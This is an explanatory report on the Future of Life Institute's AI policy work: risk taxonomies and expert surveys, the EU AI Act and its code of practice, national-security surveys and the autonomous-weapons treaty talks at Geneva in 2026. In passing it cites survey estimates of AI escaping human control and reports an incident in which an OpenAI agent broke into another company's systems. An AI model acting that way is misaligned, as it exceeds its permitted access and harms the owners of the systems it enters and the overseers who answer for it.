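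Uuk and colleagues wrote the taxonomy to work out what that definition might include. They searched three academic databases for works in English on AI and large-scale risks. Three researchers screened 1,781 documents and kept 86. The team identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk in these documents. The categories include loss of control, discrimination, damage to democracy, concentrated power and harm to animals, and the sources include opaque models and unclear responsibility.

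The taxonomy lists risks that academics have written about, and Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether any of them was plausible. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm", so they were likely to find papers on loss of control. This first version was also based on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, with fuller analysis to follow. The taxonomy can help a regulator notice a missing subject, but it is not a basis for ranking the risks.

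### What 76 experts thought would help

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 safety measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They had collected possible measures from the literature and tried out an early list of 37 on 15 people at a workshop in California before settling on the 27.

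Eight measures ranked highest both in the experts' ratings and in how often the experts chose them for a preferred set of ten. The ranges below run from the risk with the least agreement to the one with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
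| Outside review of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and similar governance | 59–79% |
| Thresholds, set by a third party, that halt work | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. That undermines the claim that regulators would be requiring something impossible, but about 40% of the experts worked for nonprofits and only about six of the 76 worked in industry, where people would know most about the practical obstacles. The order of the measures in the table is also uncertain. A result of 70% from a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random, because Uuk and colleagues selected the experts for their standing in the field.

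A more fundamental objection is that experts' agreement does not show that a measure works. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. In practice, these conditions are often not met. The list also favoured measures that experts had already recommended, which helps explain why so many were rated highly.

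The argument for the survey is that nobody can run a trial to see which rule prevents a catastrophe, and regulators have to choose before the evidence exists. A structured survey of people from several fields, with written reasons, is then better than asking a few advisers the regulator already knows. The survey is most useful for showing that support for incident reports and outside scrutiny extends beyond AI safety specialists, but it is weak evidence of how much risk an audit would remove.

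*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a later Delphi study with a larger panel of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants usually see how others answered and can revise their views. The results are still opinions, although including more people and more discussion reduces the effect of a few unusual ones.

### How much of the law came from FLI?

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still obey the EU AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. That makes the code stronger than the Berkeley profile.

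Several parts of the Act and code match what FLI or Uuk asked for. The Act covers general-purpose models and harm to society, as FLI wanted in 2021. It requires developers to report serious incidents, the measure with the highest agreement in Uuk's survey. The code adds commitments not to retaliate against whistleblowers and, with some exceptions, outside evaluation of the riskiest models.

The survey and taxonomy cannot have influenced the Act, because they came out in November 2024, after its adoption. They match the Act partly because Uuk and colleagues took their definition of systemic risk and the survey's four risks from it. The survey and taxonomy could have influenced the code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, a co-author of the survey, was involved in drafting the code, though according to the paper the research began earlier and was entirely unrelated to that role.

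The code would probably have included incident reports and outside testing even if its drafters had not heard from FLI. Most of the 27 measures were already in government guidance, academic papers or the policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and some came from the first version of the Berkeley profile. Anyone drafting a code in 2025 would have read many of the same documents.

FLI has a better claim to have influenced the decision to cover general-purpose AI. EU member states began adding provisions on it to their drafts a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and FLI was already asking for them by then. The release forced lawmakers to address the subject and is the usual explanation for the chapter. Academics and other campaign groups had also noticed the gap, and companies that build products on other firms' models had their own reasons to want duties placed on the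 developers. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models, while the European Parliament's negotiators insisted on them. FLI probably helped to put the issue on the agenda early, but the final agreement depended on the governments and legislators who could vote on it.

The law also falls well short of what FLI wants. In 2025 Aguirre was still calling for developers to need a licence before they release a model, but the law does not require one. Uuk's taxonomy has 13 categories of risk, but the code lists only four that every signatory must assess for its most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, but have more freedom to decide which of them matter.

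## Government policy, national security and autonomous weapons: Brakel, Chaudhry and Hehir

Mark Brakel leads FLI's work with governments. The FLI page *Mark Brakel* lists a degree from Oxford, a master's from Johns Hopkins and a posting at the Dutch embassy in Iraq. Brakel joined FLI around the spring of 2021, when the European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act, and was regional director for European policy before leading the whole policy team. SCAI's *Mark BRAKEL* (2025), a conference biography, gives the title as "Director of Policy", without the word "Global". FLI still sometimes used the shorter title in September 2026, so "Global Director" is probably a new name for much the same job. A biography from AIDAQ in Berlin lists briefings to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the European Parliament and the defence committee of the German Bundestag.

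### Brakel's case for binding rules

Brakel set out the case at length in the Future of Life Institute interview *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*. He recorded it with Gus Docker in November 2023, on the second morning of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries there had just issued a statement on the potentially catastrophic risks of AI. Some of the organisations attending favoured "responsible scaling", under which a company promises to hold back a model if tests show it is too dangerous.

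Brakel thought such promises were helpful but left too much out. They did not require companies to register their models and did not settle who was liable if a model caused massive harm. They also had the same weakness as the Berkeley profile, since a careful company may lose ground to a careless one unless the law binds both.

Docker first put to Brakel the common objection that AI will have moved on by the time laws apply. Brakel accepted that a disaster could come before the rules did, but saw this as a reason to start sooner, because democratic governments need time to debate, set up departments and hire experts. When Brakel joined FLI, many people in AI safety wanted to do research for a few more years and call in the government once AI became terribly dangerous, a plan Brakel found "deeply frustrating".

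Regulating early might produce bad rules for a technology that nobody yet understands. Brakel replied that an overly strict law deprives people of some benefits until legislators loosen it, whereas a weak one is hard to fix because a second AI law would get little attention. Docker pointed out that regulations are also hard to remove. Brakel agreed but said a substantial risk of extinction would justify some delay. This argument will persuade only people who already think the risk is substantial, and a parliament too busy to strengthen a law may also be too busy to relax it.

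Brakel expected few benefits to be lost under strict rules for the riskiest general systems, because the rules would not apply to narrow tools such as AlphaFold. Javorsky later relied on the same distinction in an essay on cancer.

Strict rules could also help the biggest AI companies by shutting out smaller rivals. Brakel compared this with medicine, where people can no longer sell a homemade potion as a cure and society accepts a more concentrated industry in return for drugs that work. To limit the concentration of power in AI, Brakel suggested an international research institution under democratic oversight. Brakel only sketched this idea, and without such an institution, the concern about concentration is not fully answered.

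Brakel's favourite rule would make companies publish the risks they find in their own products. A company that has published a risk will work harder to reduce it, if only to protect its reputation. Brakel admitted that company lawyers would object, because a published list is evidence that the company knew about the risks. For the same reason, some companies might avoid looking for risks. Audits would help prevent that, and Brakel wanted independent auditors to test the most capable models against set measures.

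Some of the policy efforts that encouraged Brakel in 2023 have since been reversed or failed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which required companies to share safety test results with the US government. The broad AI bill that Senator Chuck Schumer was preparing never became law.

FLI's demands have become more specific and more drastic. In its recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan, FLI asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence. On 28 September 2026, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state and called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. FLI had already asked for a pause in some AI development in 2023. But in the interview, Brakel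 mostly discussed disclosure, audits and liability, which would let companies continue development under supervision.

### Chaudhry's work in Washington

Hamza Chaudhry takes the Future of Life Institute's concerns to officials and experts who deal with weapons, intelligence and cyber defence. According to the institute's *Hamza Chaudhry*, his job combines grantmaking with lobbying the federal government. It covers AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, the use of AI in military systems such as nuclear command and control, and the security of computing hardware.

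Grants let FLI work through organisations that security officials already know. FLI paid for the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on how AI interacts with biological, cyber, nuclear and other dangers. The Federation's earlier report on AI and cybersecurity (2026) includes three papers that experts received before a meeting, one by Chaudhry and two by Oliver Stephenson of the Federation.

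Chaudhry also speaks to people whose main worry is China. The Vandenberg Coalition's podcast interview with Chaudhry, *Can We Make AI Safer?*, starts from the premise that the United States must keep its lead in AI, and covers the benefits and risks of using AI in defence.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Chaudhry made three specific recommendations at an event in September 2026. One was a programme to get AI cyber defences to water systems, rural power companies and local governments. Large companies and the federal government will probably get good tools first, and Chaudhry worries that many smaller organisations will have none. People can support this practical proposal whatever they think about superintelligence.

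Another was for detailed official talks with China about AI in weapons, cyber operations and nuclear systems, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Finally, Chaudhry wanted analysts to work out what the government could do under its existing powers, because Congress is slow. But the next president can easily undo executive action, as happened with Biden's order.

### The survey of national security practitioners

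The event launched a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, with FLI's support. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Nearly half have worked for the Defense Department, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

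Chaudhry supported the survey but is not one of its four authors, two of whom work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and two at the Forecasting Research Institute. The authors thank Chaudhry for "invaluable support", and Chaudhry contributed a comment to IST's announcement of the work, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Biggest threats from advanced AI | 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three; 51% chose automated disinformation |
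| AI comparable to artificial general intelligence | 63% expect it by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | One in four put it at 10% or higher |
| Risk of catastrophe compared with the level they find acceptable | 61% of those who answered both questions put it at or above that level |
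| Risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% think AI will increase it |
| Whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation; 26% said it is difficult or impossible |

IST's publicity overstated some of these results. Mauro quotes the lead author as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median response was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this was possible but unlikely.

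The 61% figure includes people who found the risk just acceptable because their estimate exactly equalled their limit. Most respondents put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, so many of them must have set a very low limit, which is reasonable when the harm is global. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) attributes the result to a majority of "national security experts" without stating that the figure excludes people who skipped either question.

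The sample is also limited, because IST looked for people with relevant experience, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Their views may differ from those of officials who rarely think about AI, and their answers are weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian officials see the same dangers. The survey closed just before a widely reported incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems, so respondents might give different answers now. FLI, which helped pay for the survey, has an interest in results that support stronger rules.

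Even so, forecasters have found these people hard to reach, and many of them have no connection with FLI's campaigns. They also shared one of the worries that Docker raised with Brakel. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they feared the government depends so much on AI companies for expertise that the companies could shape the rules.

### The weapons campaign before Hehir

In the 2023 interview, Brakel defended the EU's decision to leave military uses out of the AI Act. He argued that NATO members disagreed too much about autonomous weapons, and that including them could have prevented the whole law from passing. FLI has campaigned separately for an international treaty on those weapons.

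The campaign against autonomous weapons began with publicity. An open letter from AI and robotics researchers has collected more than 34,000 signatures. A later pledge, whose signatories say that people should never delegate the decision to kill to a machine, has more than 5,000. According to the Future of Life Institute, Ariel Conn was its Director of Communications/Outreach and Weapons Policy Advisor. Combining the two jobs made sense while the campaign relied so heavily on public attention.

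FLI's best-known contribution is *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find particular people and kill them with explosive charges. It made a technical subject easy to understand, but drew attention to one extreme kind of weapon. FLI still uses "slaughterbots" as a name for autonomous weapons, although diplomats also have to deal with much less dramatic systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

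Emilia Javorsky took the campaign against autonomous weapons to people working in health and diplomacy. FLI published a letter from 276 people in global health who based their opposition on a doctor's commitment to do no harm, and Javorsky attended a panel at the 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons.

### Hehir and the case for a treaty

Anna Hehir worked for the Australian foreign ministry for six years, including at its embassy in France, and at the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. The Future of Life Institute's page *Anna Hehir* gives an earlier title, Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems. Her current title, Head of Military AI Governance, is broader and also covers software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer decides on each attack, but the officer may approve a mistaken recommendation.

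The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, are highly unpredictable or operate beyond meaningful human control, and for states to regulate the rest. The ban would cover a drone that searches a town and attacks anyone its software classifies as a fighter. A ship's defence system that fires only at incoming missiles could be legal if the crew understood how it would behave and could switch it off.

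"Meaningful human control" is the hardest part to define. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position FLI supports, has proposed practical limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and the scale of its use. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time. These limits matter because a commander can predict what a weapon will hit in ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not in a week over a city.

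The legal argument for a treaty is that soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, which software is unlikely to do reliably on a crowded battlefield. The moral argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. This argument would justify a ban however good the technology became, but governments that care mainly about results will not be persuaded by it. FLI adds the security argument that cheap weapons of this kind could spread to terrorists.

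Autonomous weapons also have military advantages. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, explains that they can keep working when an enemy cuts the radio link to the operator. They can also make up for a shortage of soldiers and, if they are cheap, an army can afford to lose them. FLI's proposal would allow some of these uses, such as attacks on vehicles within a limited area. But supporters of a treaty should admit that a ban on targeting people would still deprive a badly outnumbered army of something useful.

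Checking compliance would also be difficult. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets, and an inspector might see no difference. The usual reply is that bans can work without inspections. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, and such lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. Brakel argued similarly about AI laws in 2023, saying that most people follow a rule without waiting for a court to enforce it. However, blinding lasers offered armies much less than autonomy does, and an army that is losing a war has strong reasons to cheat. A treaty could require commanders to record who authorised an attack and within what limits. These records would help investigators afterwards, but a government could still falsify them.

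Blanchard, who works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks that a "ban or bust" debate leads people to overlook other options. States could agree on political declarations or on guidance about existing law, and build towards binding rules. Critics worry that a weak agreement would use up the political will for a stronger one. In 2019 states agreed on principles confirming that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. Seven years later they had still not fully agreed on a definition of the weapons, which suggests that modest steps don't necessarily lead to bigger ones.

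### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons. The CCW takes decisions by consensus. Supporters value this rule because it keeps the big military powers in the talks, but it also lets any one member state block a proposal.

FLI tried to build pressure before the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva on 16–21 November 2026. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. According to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Hehir argued there that states had already agreed on a draft text by consensus and that the "clear next step" was to negotiate. But Løvold (2026),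 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the September text as heavily watered down and says both countries weakened it.

Published claims about support for a treaty differ mainly because they measure different things. FLI reported that more than 70 states had signed joint statements in September saying they were willing to start negotiations in November. That total combines several statements and equals a little over half of the CCW's roughly 130 members, or about a third of the world's states. Løvold reports that a "clear majority" at the conference backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but gives no number. He says that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

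Larger totals come from outside the CCW. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but the resolution called for more consultations and did not start treaty negotiations. FLI's phrase "the vast majority of countries" fits that vote much better than it fits the September statements. A clear majority of CCW members probably wanted negotiations in November, though the published figures are not enough to show how large a majority.

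Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference on Monday. By Thursday evening, the important parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. One suggested change would replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another would replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

Supporters kept making concessions through Friday night. They gave up the promise of a binding protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for negotiations on an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words too. By 3:30 a.m. the words were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without having decided its legal force.

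The consensus rule made this outcome likely. Russia could accept having no agreement, while the treaty's supporters badly wanted one, so each new draft moved towards Russia's position. Løvold's account relies partly on what delegates said about closed meetings, and Løvold clearly favours a treaty. The account gives much more detail about Russia's refusals than about those of the United States, so the headline's claim that the two were equally to blame is less certain than the outcome itself.

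The outcome keeps the subject under discussion, and a later meeting could still turn the instrument into a binding protocol, though any CCW member could veto that step too. FLI's response came from its chair, Max Tegmark, and included no comment from Hehir. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

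States could do that through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or by negotiating among themselves. A group of governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines among themselves after talks under the CCW failed to produce a ban. Most of the world's countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set rules for many armies and make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. It would not bind the countries that refused to negotiate in Geneva, and their neighbours might not want to give up weapons that those countries kept.
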